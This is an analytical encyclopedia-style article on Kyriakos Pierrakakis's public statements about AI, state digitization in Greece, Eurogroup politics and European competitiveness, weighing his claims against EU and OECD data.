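# Kyriakos Pierrakakis's speeches on AI, state capacity and European competitiveness

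## Pierrakakis's offices and the European debate he speaks in

Kyriakos Pierrakakis (born 1983) is a Greek politician and computer scientist. He has been Greece's minister of economy and finance since March 2025 and president of the Eurogroup, the informal body of euro-country finance ministers, since December 2025. Earlier he ran the ministry that moved much of the Greek state's business online. In speeches, press remarks and interviews, he has argued that a state must digitize itself before it can use artificial intelligence, that Europe has to build technology companies as well as regulate them, and that AI brings risks for security, finance and jobs.

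Although a finance minister does not write AI law, his ministry decides how much the state can spend on computing, training and support for people who lose their jobs. He and his European colleagues also shape the rules for banks and for the capital markets where young companies raise money. In *Remarks by Kyriakos Pierrakakis following the Eurogroup meeting of 9 July 2026*, Pierrakakis (2026) said that competitiveness, technology, AI, energy security and geopolitics "are no longer separate policy areas", and that finance ministers have to assess how they all affect growth and public budgets.

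Pierrakakis is better trained for these subjects than most finance ministers. The Council of the EU's official biography, *Kyriakos Pierrakakis*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the Athens University of Economics and Business, a master's in public policy from Harvard and a master's in technology and policy from MIT, which he finished in 2009. He began in politics with the centre-left party PASOK and sat on the Greek team that negotiated with the country's creditors during the debt crisis. From 2015 to 2019 he directed research at the Athens think-tank diaNEOsis. He joined the centre-right New Democracy in 2016, and several months before the 2019 election he took on the job of drafting a plan to digitize the state.

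Pierrakakis became minister of digital governance when New Democracy won the July 2019 election, and he stayed until May 2023. His responsibilities included gov.gr, the state's single portal for digital public services. He was minister of education from June 2023 to March 2025, and his reforms included a legal framework for foreign universities, online tutoring and a restriction on smartphones in schools. He became finance minister in March 2025.

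The euro countries' finance ministers elected Pierrakakis Eurogroup president on 11 December 2025. He took office the next day, succeeding Paschal Donohoe of Ireland, who had left for the World Bank. Eunews (2025) reported that Germany's support had decided the contest and that the term ends on 11 June 2028. Becatoros (2025), in *Greek finance minister elected as Eurogroup president*, wrote that the result would have been unthinkable ten years earlier, when Greece nearly had to leave the euro. The European Stability Mechanism, the euro countries' rescue fund, which was one of Greece's lenders, announced that he also chairs its Board of Governors for as long as he is Eurogroup president.

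### What the Eurogroup can and cannot do

The Eurogroup dates from 1997 and has very little legal basis. Under the *Protocol (No 14) on the Euro Group*, a two-article annex to the EU treaties, the ministers "shall meet informally" to discuss the responsibilities they share for the single currency, and they elect a president for two and a half years. They usually meet once a month, the day before Ecofin, the formal council of finance ministers from all member states. Ecofin is responsible for EU policy on the economy, taxation and financial regulation. The president chairs the Eurogroup's meetings, sets their agendas, draws up the work programme and represents the group abroad, according to the Council of the EU's *How the Eurogroup works*.

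Much of the Eurogroup's work concerns budgets. On 9 July 2026, for example, the ministers adopted a joint statement on the euro area's overall fiscal stance and another on Austria's draft budget for 2027. These are political commitments that the Eurogroup cannot enforce in law. The EU's highest court addressed its legal status in 2020, when it ruled against people who had lost money in the 2013 restructuring of Cyprus's banks and had sued the EU for damages, naming the Eurogroup among those responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 160/20* (2020) explains that the Eurogroup is an intergovernmental body with no competence of its own and cannot punish a government that ignores an agreement made there, so its conduct cannot make the Union liable.

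In practice it has more influence than that. Transparency International EU points out that the Council adopts what the Eurogroup has agreed beforehand without further debate, and quotes Klaus Regling, then head of the rescue fund, who thought the group already worked as "a government of sorts". But this applies only to matters that finance ministers control. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is single-market legislation. The Commission proposes changes to it, and the European Parliament and the Council, with all 27 states voting, accept, rewrite or reject them. A Eurogroup president who thinks the law is too burdensome can say so in public and press his own government to act, but he cannot formally propose an amendment.

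As chair of the Eurogroup, Pierrakakis can choose what his colleagues discuss, and he has used this power. At the first meeting he chaired, on 19 January 2026, the common priorities he named included the investment union, the single market and the digital euro, according to Protothema's *Pierrakakis after the Eurogroup* (2026). On 11 June the ministers discussed Europe's technological sovereignty, or its ability to obtain key technologies without depending on a single foreign supplier. The Council of the EU (2026) lists David Eaves, a professor at University College London, as the invited speaker. On 9 July they discussed AI and cybersecurity, joined by finance ministers from outside the euro area and, as a guest, Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral.

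That July session produced no common position on AI. The Council of the EU's *Eurogroup, 9 July 2026* (2026) records an agreed statement on digital finance but only a discussion of AI. Pierrakakis's statements on AI therefore express his own view, or at most his presidency's position, which the other ministers have not endorsed.

### The Draghi and Letta reports and the AI Act

European politicians take much of their vocabulary on this subject from two 2024 reports, both by former Italian prime ministers. Enrico Letta's *Much More Than a Market*, published in April, proposed adding a fifth freedom, for research, innovation and knowledge, to the single market's free movement of goods, services, people and capital. Letta also wanted governments to open up finance, energy and telecommunications, which they had largely kept national. He estimated that some €300 billion of European savings goes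 to foreign markets each year, mostly to the United States. To direct more of this money to European companies, he proposed a savings and investments union that would join up national capital markets. He also proposed a "28th regime", which would let a company choose one EU-wide set of business rules in place of the 27 national ones.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered his report on competitiveness to the European Commission in September 2024. In a speech a year later, published as the European Commission's *One year after the Draghi report* (2025), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen listed the report's three main parts: closing the innovation gap with the United States and China, combining decarbonisation with competitiveness, and reducing dependencies on other countries. The first is the most relevant to AI. Draghi traced most of Europe's recent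 productivity lag behind America to digital technology. He argued that Europeans have ideas and start companies, but the companies stop growing because the market is fragmented, venture capital is scarce and the rules are burdensome. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Close to 30% of the "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi estimated that Europe needs an extra €750 to €800 billion of investment a year, or 4.4 to 4.7% of the EU's output.

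Some figures mentioned alongside Draghi's report come from other sources. Von der Leyen was citing the International Monetary Fund when she compared the barriers inside the single market to a tariff of 45% on goods and 110% on services. In the same speech, she presented the Commission's proposal for a Competitiveness Fund of more than €400 billion, which Parliament and the Council still had to agree to.

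The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if they manage the risks, keep technical documentation, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. The rules for chatbots and artificially generated images are lighter and mainly require that people know they are dealing with AI. Most other software faces no new obligations. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties, which are stricter for the most powerful models.

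The high-risk category covers parts of Pierrakakis's own field. It includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or help an authority decide who receives public benefits. Banks, insurers and any government that wants to use AI in its public services therefore have to take the Act into account.

In her September 2025 speech, von der Leyen had promised a package to simplify digital rules. The part that amends the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), those duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they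 start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. As well as loosening the law, the amendment added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

These dates affect how to read anything Pierrakakis has said about the weight of European regulation. When he spoke in June and early July 2026, the high-risk duties were still due to start within weeks, but by his remarks in Athens that autumn they were more than a year away.

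### The record of his speeches

Eurogroup meetings are confidential, so nobody outside the room knows what Pierrakakis tells his colleagues about AI. The public record is uneven, and its most dependable part is what officials publish. The Council of the EU lists his formal remarks in its *Eurogroup document register*, and the remarks of 9 July 2026 are available in full. Even official versions can differ slightly. In the full text, Pierrakakis wants the next generation of AI champions to stay "here in Europe", while the Council's summary of the meeting quotes the same sentence with only "in Europe".

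A prepared text may also differ from what the speaker said aloud. The Commission's office in Cyprus posted von der Leyen's anniversary speech on the Draghi report with the usual warning, "Check against delivery". The Luxembourg office's version, *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2025), has extra lines about NATO and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi that read like remarks added at the lectern. The extra lines do not change her argument. Published texts of this sort are reliable for a speaker's reasoning and figures, and nearly always for the wording.

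Interviews are edited, and official publications usually clear the text with the person interviewed, so these interviews are good evidence of what Pierrakakis was willing to say publicly. One example is his interview with the European Central Bank's supervision newsletter, though it was mainly about the banking market. The Council of the EU's *Kyriakos Pierrakakis* page highlighted the interview in August 2026.

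Much of what Pierrakakis has said about AI since the summer of 2026 comes from stage conversations, which are the weakest source for his exact words. Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *Κ. Πιερρακάκης*, reported that he appeared with the American columnist Thomas Friedman at the Athens Democracy Forum, held from 29 September to 1 October. In the headline of Skai.gr's *Κ. Πιερρακάκης* (2026), he says that no state is strong enough to "manage" AI alone. Παπαδόπουλος (2026), in *Πιερρακάκης*, used the same headline, word for word, 46 minutes later. The two outlets were probably working from a single press release or agency report, in which case their agreement confirms nothing. The next morning, iefimerida.gr's *Πιερρακάκης* (2026) reported him as saying, apparently at the same event, that no country can "regulate" AI alone. That is a different claim, since a government can manage a technology through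 spending, security and procurement without passing any law about it. Both versions support the view that he wants states to cooperate, but neither is reliable enough to support an argument about regulation in particular.

Φεσσά (2026), in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, printed what looks like the same conversation as questions and answers, which at least keeps each reply next to its question. Pierrakakis very likely spoke English with Friedman, and again at London Business School about two months later. Τρεμούλης (2026), in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι η μακροοικονομική δύναμη της εποχής μας*, and News 24/7's *Πιερρακάκης για ΑΙ* (2026) both reported the London speech in Greek, so putting their quotations back into English means translating them a second time.

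His main public statements on AI between 2025 and early December 2026 are:

- 19 September 2025, Copenhagen: statement on arrival at an informal meeting of finance ministers, in Protothema (2025).
- 11 June 2026: remark on technological sovereignty at the Eurogroup, in a Council extract.
- 9 July 2026: press remarks after the Eurogroup's session on AI and cybersecurity, in full.
- 1 October 2026 (date of the first reports), Athens: conversation with Friedman at the Athens Democracy Forum, in Greek press accounts.
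- 17 November 2026 (date of the report): public discussion on Greece and AI, in iefimerida.gr's *Πιερρακάκης* (2026).
- 1 December 2026 (date of the reports): speech on AI and the economy at London Business School, in Greek press accounts.

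## The digitized state as the basis for AI, 2019 to November 2026

When Pierrakakis became minister of digital governance in 2019, AI was already appearing in conference titles, but he was not very interested in it. He told the Cyber Greece conference on 22 October 2025 that when people asked him about AI, he used to give "a bit of a cynical answer", which was that he cared more about the plain "I". He meant systems with some rudimentary intelligence, in a state where people carried a sheet of paper from the second floor of an office to the third and back because nobody knew where it belonged. In the full text, in Protothema's *Pierrakakis* (2025), he explains why he thinks a state has to digitize itself before it can use AI.

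### What he built at gov.gr

His ministry first had to count the services the state already offered online. Pierrakakis said in a late 2022 speech, reported by Greek City Times, that nobody had known the number, which turned out to be 501. The gov.gr portal opened early in the pandemic and offered 575 services by July 2020, according to Protothema's *Greece*. Most of these had probably existed already on separate websites, so the portal's main benefit at first was making them easier to find. The number grew to 1,500 by late 2022 and to more than 2,250 by the portal's sixth anniversary in 2026. At the anniversary event, which To Vima covered, Pierrakakis called electronic prescriptions one of the most important services of the pandemic. He also said that numbers were not the only measure of success, and that the biggest change was in what citizens expected from the state.

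Pierrakakis has often cited numbers, above all the count of digital transactions. In a 2021 speech in Thessaloniki, he gave 8.8 million for 2018, 34 million for 2019 and 94 million for 2020 (Greek Reporter, 2021). In late 2022, he put that year's total at one billion and told his audience to divide it by the population to see how many queues they had avoided. Greece has a little over 10 million people, so this would mean nearly 100 queues per person that year.

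The figure is so large because the ministry defines a transaction broadly. According to Naftemporiki's *Digital transactions with the state exceed 1.45 billion euros in 2023*, the ministry counts every login with tax-office or online-banking credentials, and every time one public register passes data to another with the person's consent. In 2022 it also began to count some tax and customs transactions it had previously left out. Pierrakakis had expected a total of just over 300 million for 2021, and the official figure for 2022 was 1.227 billion, so the wider definition may explain much of the increase. The 18.5% rise from 2022 to 2023, when the total reached 1.45 billion, is a better guide to growth.

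The best figure for the benefit to people comes from an evaluation of 39 digitization and simplification measures. The evaluation found savings of more than €562 million and 205 million sheets of paper a year, according to Ellada24.

### From online forms to AI

In the Cyber Greece speech, Pierrakakis said that nobody had designed the Greek state. Hundreds of politicians and officials had legislated over the years without an "architect", so one procedure took 10 steps and another took 15. He blamed this on the registers (of births, taxes, property and so on), which could not exchange data, so citizens had to carry the information themselves.

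His solution was to give one ministry responsibility for the whole system, like a company's chief information officer. This ministry would let people prove their identity online, link the registers so that they exchange data automatically (interoperability), and store the resulting data in large pools. He said these steps together created the conditions for the state to move on to AI. The digital assistant on gov.gr came next, and after that he wanted machine learning in every part of the public sector.

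He has since put more weight on the law. In a December 2025 social media post, reproduced in Capital.gr's *Pierrakakis* (2025), he wrote that Greece had had the hardware but not the software, by which he meant the right institutional and administrative architecture. He added that digital policy "does not start with technology" but with governance, legislation and the way the state operates. This makes sense because a tax office that has the data and the cables still needs legal permission to share a person's income with a benefits agency. Protothema (2025) reported that in Dublin two weeks earlier he had described the same thing from the citizen's side, saying that people do not care about Ministry A or Ministry B and simply want service.

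### One application, before and after

Suppose a mother applies for a child benefit that depends on her income, the number of her children and where she lives. Before the registers are linked, she has to collect a paper certificate for each of these from a different office and take them to a fourth, where a clerk checks them against the rules.

If the government puts the form online but leaves the registers separate, she no longer has to travel to hand it in, but she still needs the three certificates, which she scans and uploads, and the clerk still checks them by hand. If the government also links the registers, she logs in and consents, and the system fetches her income, her children's birth records and her address for her to confirm. By the official definition, this one application would add four transactions to the national total: a log-in and three exchanges between registers. The number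 of services on gov.gr, however, is the same whether or not the registers are linked.

Even if the registers were separate, an AI assistant could tell her in plain language which certificates she needs, read the scans and fill in the form. But it would have nothing to compare the certificates with, so it could not reliably tell whether one was out of date or false. With linked registers, it could notice from a birth record that she had become eligible and offer her the benefit before she applied. It could also explain a refusal by pointing to the income on file, or alert the clerk when two registers disagreed.

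Much of this does not need AI. An ordinary program can compare an income with a threshold, and most of the time the mother saves comes from the links themselves. A new danger is that a wrong entry in one register now affects every decision that relies on it. Systems of this kind fall into the AI Act's high-risk category. Greece is writing the Act into national law with a 2026 bill that also amends a 2022 technology law from Pierrakakis's time at the digital ministry, according to the State General Accounting Office's report on the bill.

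Greece's existing assistant, mAIgov, is much more modest. A government document sent to the Hellenic Parliament describes it as a tool that helps people search for services and procedures in everyday language. This requires an accurate catalogue of services, but not linked registers. Even assistants of this type are not yet dependable everywhere. Sogeti, one of the firms behind the EU's yearly comparison of online public services, mentions concerns about the maturity of government chatbots across Europe.

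Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis has described another use of AI that probably depends little on linked registers. In November 2025 he said that AI tools in a public-sector pilot had cut the time to review notarial documents from nearly two hours to 10 minutes. Ta Nea's *Mitsotakis says Europe can build its own powerful AI models* (2025) gives the times but no error rate, so it is hard to know how much checking staff still had to do. On the same occasion, however, he made a point that supports Pierrakakis, saying that Greece's centralized state gives uniform access to data, especially in health care, and that this makes it much easier to work with AI companies.

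### How he restated the argument

At Cyber Greece, Pierrakakis presented AI "in every aspect of the economy and the state" as the next step in Greece's digital strategy. He cited the COVID-19 vaccination system, which Greek engineers had built, as evidence that the country could manage it. He said an acquaintance in Geneva had phoned him to ask for an appointment in Greece because it was difficult to get one in Switzerland. He also credited digital tools in the tax administration with reducing tax evasion. He did not overstate these successes, calling them "islands" that showed more was possible.

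A year later, on 1 October 2026, he applied the argument to other countries in his conversation with Thomas Friedman at the Athens Democracy Forum. He said that many governments had not yet finished digitizing, and called interoperability, the use of data and digital transformation necessary conditions for using AI in health, education and services to citizens. He also complained that politicians pay more attention to vocabulary than to implementation. According to Skai.gr's Greek account, he called institutions "the software of our societies" and said they have to change to suit an AI economy. He had spoken of "the software of democracy" at Cyber Greece, but in Athens he added that economists and lawyers can no longer design policy by themselves and that people who understand technology have to take part. Skai.gr's longer report the next morning quoted him as saying that "we need to redesign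 our states and our institutions".

He returned to Greece's own prospects on 16 November 2026, at the GenAI Summit. His interviewer, Christos Tarantilis, a partner at the consulting firm EY Greece (Bankwars.gr, 2026), asked him to name the one reform that would make Greece competitive in AI by 2030. Pierrakakis chose the full digitization of the state, which he said had begun but was not finished. According to Newpost (2026), he described gov.gr as only the visible side of that reform. He said the work behind it consisted of linking data, digitizing the economy, mapping every public service from the birth of a child to the death of a relative, and reducing the steps in each. He added that the government knew exactly which services it still had to digitize.

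He also said that, besides a fully digital environment and large pools of data, a country needs people trained to use the data and ask the right questions. This last condition had been less prominent at Cyber Greece.

### Greece's scores

At the GenAI Summit, Pierrakakis said that Greece was already above the European average in digital public services and would be among Europe's best within four years. The EU's own figures do not support the first claim, at least for services to citizens. They come from the eGovernment Benchmark, in which trained evaluators pose as ordinary users to test 96 services connected with nine life events, such as moving house or starting a business, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Lithuanian digital public services remain among best in EU*. The EU average for citizens' services was 84.6 out of 100 in the 2026 edition, up from 82.3 the year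 before, according to Capgemini (2026). The Hellenic Federation of Enterprises, an industry association, put Greece at 77 for services to citizens and 79 for services to businesses, according to To Vima's *Digital transformation*. The citizens' score is below the EU average in either year. In 2025, the European Commission noted only limited yearly progress in Greek services for citizens.

Figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have supported him better. The 2025 edition of its Digital Government Index gave Greece 0.71 against an average of 0.70, ahead of countries such as Italy and Finland, according to Greek Reporter's *Greece Outpaces OECD Average in Digital Transformation; Challenges Remain* (2026). But the lead over the average is narrow, and Greece did not take part in the previous edition, so its progress since then can't be measured. The index also relies largely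 on what governments report about their strategies, rules and shared systems, while the EU's evaluators test what a user can do. Greece may well have good foundations and somewhat worse services, which would fit a reform that is still under way.

By the end of 2025 the state had scanned 817.5 million pages from its archives, 68% of the planned total, according to Protothema's *The digital transformation of 2025 in Greece* (2025). The state still had nearly 400 million pages to scan by the summer 2026 deadline.

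A scandal at OPEKEPE, the agency that pays EU farm subsidies in Greece, shows that electronic applications are of little use without reliable checks. Farmers already applied electronically, but in 2025 European prosecutors accused claimants of collecting subsidies for pasture that they neither owned nor rented. The government has since moved the agency under the tax authority, which holds property and income records, and the government's *Συγκεντρωτικά στοιχεία Απολογισμός κυβερνητικού έργου για το 2025* (2026) lists this among the 15 most important reforms of 2025. Pierrakakis's argument suggests that better links between registers might have exposed the false claims sooner. But the prosecutors also suspected agency officials, and linking registers does not stop an official willing to override the checks.

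### Whether digitization is enough

Greek companies are far behind the EU average in using AI. In 2025, 19.95% of EU firms with at least ten employees used it, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Inzonex's *AI & industrial efficiency in Greece* gives the Greek share in the same survey as 8.93%. Only a few countries were lower, including Bulgaria at 8.5%, Poland at 8.4% and Romania at 5.2%. The highest shares were 42% in Denmark and 37.8% in Finland, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The comparison with Finland is awkward for Pierrakakis, because Finland scored below Greece on the OECD's index of digital government but its firms were four times as likely to use AI.

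Greeks seem willing to use AI. In 2025, 44.09% of people in Greece used generative AI, against an EU average of 32.66%, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Greece snapshot digital skills*. The same page reports persistent gaps in digital skills and a low share of IT specialists in the workforce. Small companies have particular trouble, and Naftemporiki's *Slow SMEs digitalization emerges as a competitiveness challenge for Greece* names the skills shortage as a key obstacle. Eurostat's survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are very common in Greece, so the situation is probably worse than the survey shows.

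Pierrakakis makes two claims. The first is that a state must digitize before it can use AI. This is convincing for decisions about benefits or medical treatment, which require current and authoritative records. It is too strong for searching a catalogue or reading documents, which AI can do in a half-digitized state. AI can even speed up digitization, since current models are good at extracting data from scanned pages. The second claim is that full digitization is the reform that would let Greece play a leading role in AI. The evidence is against this, or at least against digitization being enough by itself. After seven years of rapid work on digitizing the state, Greek firms remain near the bottom of the European table for AI adoption. To adopt AI, a company needs staff who can use the tools, money to pay for them and a task that makes them worth having, and linking government registers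 does not provide these.

Pierrakakis has acknowledged part of this. At Cyber Greece he called it a "paradox" that the state had moved faster than much of the private sector, and said Greek productivity was still too low. At the GenAI Summit, Tarantilis asked whether technology could change an economy that still relies on tourism and other low-productivity industries. Pierrakakis partly rejected the premise. He said the economic model had already changed a great deal, and that exports had doubled as a share of GDP while investment had closed more than 70% of its gap with the European average.

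Newpost reports slightly less favourable figures from his answer. Investment started at 11% of GDP, the forecast for 2027 is 17.7% and the European average is 21%, which means that Greece will have closed 67% of the gap. At Cyber Greece a year earlier, he had cited a budget forecast of 18%. More importantly, higher investment does not show that productivity has risen, and he conceded that Greek productivity was still far below the European average. He thought that AI could play a decisive, even existential, part in changing this.

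## Europe's technology gap and the weight of regulation, September 2025 to October 2026

Pierrakakis thinks Europe has much the same fault he found in the Greek state, with many separate systems that nobody designed to work together. He made this case to other finance ministers before he became their chair. Arriving at an informal meeting in Copenhagen on 19 September 2025, a year after Draghi delivered his report, he said its lesson was to be more ambitious. Removing the barriers between national economies would not be enough, he said in a statement printed in Protothema's *Pierrakakis from Eurogroup-ECOFIN*. Governments also had to join forces on digital infrastructure such as telecommunications, and to simplify and modernise how they buy AI and cybersecurity. He did not want Europe to settle for "a risk-managed economy".

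Procurement did not become a large part of Pierrakakis's argument in his main speeches of 2026, although a government contract can give a young technology company the income and reputation it needs to grow. He recommended joint purchasing mostly for defence, and telecommunications became his favourite example.

By then he was treating the two Italian reports as a settled agenda. In May 2026 he discussed them with Letta in Athens, at an event marking 40 years of the Single European Act, the treaty that prepared the single market. According to Parapolitika, he credited Letta and Draghi with giving 27 finance ministries a common vocabulary. But his Dutch colleague had told him that a capital markets union was already a Dutch priority in 2016. He said that everyone agrees with the idea in theory but adds "an asterisk that usually reflects a national interest".

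On 8 July Pierrakakis told an Economist conference in Athens that "we all agreed on the objectives" and that the open question was "by when, how quickly and in what optimal way", as the Cyprus Mail reported. This probably overstates the agreement. In a Paris discussion published a month earlier as *A Conversation with Kyriakos Pierrakakis* (Pierrakakis, 2026), he conceded that governments still disagree about "safe assets", meaning bonds that EU countries would issue jointly. Draghi put the missing investment at €750 billion or more a year, and governments have to agree on who should pay for it as well as how quickly to act.

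### The scale deficit

Pierrakakis summed up his diagnosis of Europe's technology gap most briefly on 11 June 2026, when the Eurogroup discussed technological sovereignty. The Council of the EU quotes him as saying, "Europe does not have a talent deficit. It has a scale deficit." He meant that Europeans invent things but too seldom build the global companies that sell them.

The steps in between come from the Athens and Paris conversations. A Greek start-up has a home market of about ten million people. To sell in the next country, it must deal with different company, tax and employment rules, and often a different regulator. An American competitor can reach more than 300 million customers with far fewer obstacles. The European company therefore grows more slowly, or spends more to grow at the same speed.

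A growing European start-up eventually needs a large investment. Few European venture funds are large enough to provide it, partly because households keep so much of their money in bank deposits, so the company looks for American investors. They often prefer companies registered in Delaware, the state whose corporate law they know best. The company's headquarters and stock-market listing may also end up in the United States. Pierrakakis does not object to start-ups choosing Delaware, but he said in Paris that "it shouldn't be a necessity". In an interview with POLITICO, which Euro2day's *Pierrakakis* (2026) summarised, he said that Europe needs to "stop exporting its best ideas and importing back the value they produce".

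Scarce capital and a fragmented market make each other worse. Investors expect less from a company that will struggle to leave its home market, and a company with little money cannot afford to enter the other 26 EU markets. If Pierrakakis is right, fixing only one of these problems would not be enough, because well-funded companies still could not sell across borders without a single market, and promising companies within a single market would still have to go to America for money.

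It is uncertain how high the barriers are. Like von der Leyen, Pierrakakis often cites the International Monetary Fund's comparison of these barriers to tariffs, but in Athens he acknowledged that people might question the method. The estimate for services, which is much higher than the one for goods, matters more for AI because AI companies mostly sell software and access to models.

Letta, sitting next to him, attributed the same problem partly to Europeans' taste for small projects, small cities and small firms. He said he shares that taste, but "today we are retreating due to lack of scale". He connected this to Europe's dependence on American technology and finance and on Chinese manufacturing.

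Figures on research spending fit the phrase "scale deficit" badly, because they suggest that Europe lacks more than scale. Pierre Gramegna, head of the euro countries' rescue fund, recalled in *Competitiveness for Sustainable Growth* that Pierrakakis had raised the subject at the European Investment Bank's forum in March 2026. The EU spends around 2.3% of its GDP on research and development, against 2.7% in China and 3.4% in the United States. Part of the technology gap therefore seems to open before any company tries to expand. The figures do not refute Pierrakakis, because large technology companies do a great deal of private research and Europe has few of them.

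### Savings and spectrum

His main remedy is the savings and investments union, which he described in Paris as one title for a series of separate reforms. On 8 July he called it the most important priority, because someone has to be able to finance a start-up. The union is meant to help households move some of their savings from deposits into pension plans or investment accounts. The funds managing those accounts would then buy shares or invest in venture funds that back young companies. National rules and supervisors interrupt this flow of money at almost every border.

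Several of the reforms are meant to remove the interruptions. The market integration and supervision package, which is the furthest advanced, would give more power to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor. Another reform deals with supplementary pensions. The "28th regime" would help companies, and in Paris Pierrakakis compared it to his work on gov.gr, since both are meant to simplify dealing with the state.

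He also wants bigger banks that operate across borders. In ECB Banking Supervision's *Fragmentation is a strategic vulnerability* (2026), he pointed out that banks supply around 70% of the European economy's financing, and that Europe's largest banks invest much less in technology, relative to their assets, than American ones. Greece has some standing to ask this of others, since it let the Italian bank UniCredit take a significant stake in Alpha Bank and let the exchange operator Euronext into the Athens stock exchange. Bank mergers would help AI start-ups less than the other reforms would, because banks lend against collateral and steady income, which new AI companies usually lack. Larger banks would mainly help established firms pay for new technology, and might buy more of it themselves.

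The proposal that is most clearly Pierrakakis's own is about radio spectrum, the frequencies that governments license to mobile operators. Each EU country holds its own auctions, so a company like Deutsche Telekom deals with one regulator in the United States and up to 27 in Europe, he said in Paris. When Greece auctioned its 5G frequencies, it put 25% of the proceeds into a fund for companies developing 5G applications. He proposes doing the same for the whole EU, with one auction under one regulator. Part of the proceeds would go into a fund, which the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, would use to raise a larger sum.

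Pierrakakis chose 5G because Europe already had two of the world's leading equipment makers, Ericsson and Nokia. During Donald Trump's first term, governments that wanted to avoid Chinese equipment turned to these two companies because there was no real American alternative. Europe could have used that moment to finance an industry around them. In Athens in May, he said this was a discussion for 2010, not 2026. At a forum in Aix-en-Provence in July, according to Euro2day, he said the 27 governments would most likely hold separate auctions for 6G too. By 8 July he had widened the fund's purpose from 5G applications to technological development in general. To Vima called the auction one of his more concrete proposals.

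The proposal specifies the mechanism but not the amounts. If a joint auction raised €10 billion, for example, the Greek rule would put €2.5 billion into the fund. Even if the European Investment Bank multiplied that by five, the total would be under 2% of what Draghi thought Europe needs each year. Finance ministers would also have to give up revenue that now goes to their own treasuries. And if the auction's designers tried to raise as much as possible, operators would have less left to spend on the networks. The single regulator and the larger market are probably stronger arguments for a joint auction than the fund, which would be a useful extra.

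### The Eurogroup's session on AI and what followed

In the POLITICO interview, a week before the July Eurogroup, Pierrakakis announced that he would propose a separate work stream on AI, technological innovation and technological sovereignty. He reasoned that governments short of money need a coherent strategy for choosing which technologies to back. The ministers had just finished a similar work stream on digital finance, which shows what he had in mind. They received a progress report on the technical analyses in May, according to Agence Europe's *Euro area ministers review development of digital finance*, and the Eurogroup adopted a common statement in July. A work stream on AI could give 21 or 27 governments an agreed text after some months of preparation, but not a law or a budget.

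The 9 July session with Arthur Mensch was partly about what Europe needs to develop AI. Afterwards Pierrakakis, the chair, named three conditions: a suitable environment, more capital, and companies large enough to compete globally. Valdis Dombrovskis, the European commissioner who spoke after him, mentioned AI only in connection with the resilience of the financial system and did not refer to European AI companies (*Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis at the Eurogroup press conference*). The growth side of the discussion seems to have mattered more to Pierrakakis than to Dombrovskis.

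The one formal result for AI was a place in the Council of the EU's new *Eurogroup work programme*. One of its four priorities until June 2027 is to respond to "emerging economic challenges, including energy and artificial intelligence". Pierrakakis said the ministers would also widen their discussions to technological sovereignty. He secured AI a regular place on the agenda, but the published priorities do not mention the separate work stream he had proposed.

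More has happened on capital markets. The day after the Eurogroup meeting, all 27 finance ministers committed to agreeing on the market integration and supervision package within the year. Simon Harris, the Irish minister who chaired them, said member states would have to compromise, according to the Council of the EU's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council, 10 July 2026* (2026). When the Eurogroup met on 8 October, Pierrakakis reported on energy markets, public finances, the capital markets union and the international economy. AI does not appear in the summary of his remarks in the Council's document register.

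A week later, in Bangkok, he told Charles Lichfield of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, that the era of cheap and abundant capital was over (Κουνέλη, 2026, *Πιερρακάκης στο Atlantic Council*). The average yield on European ten-year government bonds had risen from 1.1% in 2016 to 4%, and he listed growing demand for investment in AI among the causes. This makes his programme harder to carry out, because Europe is trying to raise money for its own AI companies while the AI boom, most of it American, is pushing up the price of capital for everyone.

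### His position on regulation

Pierrakakis does not appear to have said anything in public about the AI Act or its postponement, though he had good occasions to do so. The Greek parliament passed the law that applies the Act in Greece in mid-July 2026 (Κομνηνού, 2026, *AI Act*), and the postponement took effect later that month. His closest remark came in Paris, where he called Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, "an area of concern" because of its governance and the regulatory status it would have, which is hardly a complaint about too much regulation.

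His office may partly explain his silence. He said in Paris that the president's role "does not allow you to express your own mind", only the consensus. But in at least four speeches he has promoted the joint spectrum auction, on which there is no consensus.

In Paris, Pierrakakis gave Europe three options: "you build, you lead, and you regulate". He said Europe should lead where it already has strong companies, and build new ones where security requires it or where it could catch up quickly, as it once did with Airbus and the Galileo satellites. For everything else, since money is limited, it should be "a really smart, really surgical regulator". This implies that Europe cannot be only a regulator, but that regulation will remain its way to influence the technologies it continues to buy from others.

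His example was the cloud, the rented computing on which most AI runs. In Aix he said that three American companies hold about two-thirds of the European market and no European company has more than 2%, so the cloud was not the most obvious place to look for a European leader. He would rather have regulators who understand the technology well enough to deal with those companies. Others in Brussels are less willing to leave the market to them. After the June Eurogroup, Dombrovskis named AI, cloud and chips as central to Europe's future growth, and presented the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package as a way to reduce such dependencies. Pierrakakis's choice is cheaper, but it is hard to reconcile with his hope for European AI champions, which would then have to rely on American computing or build their own.

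Pierrakakis usually complains that Europe has 27 versions of its rules. On telecommunications he asked for "one rulebook, one regulator, one auction, and one philosophy". On financial markets he wants a stronger ESMA, which is not a deregulator's position. He argues that faster innovation requires more capable supervisors and that building them 27 times over makes little sense.

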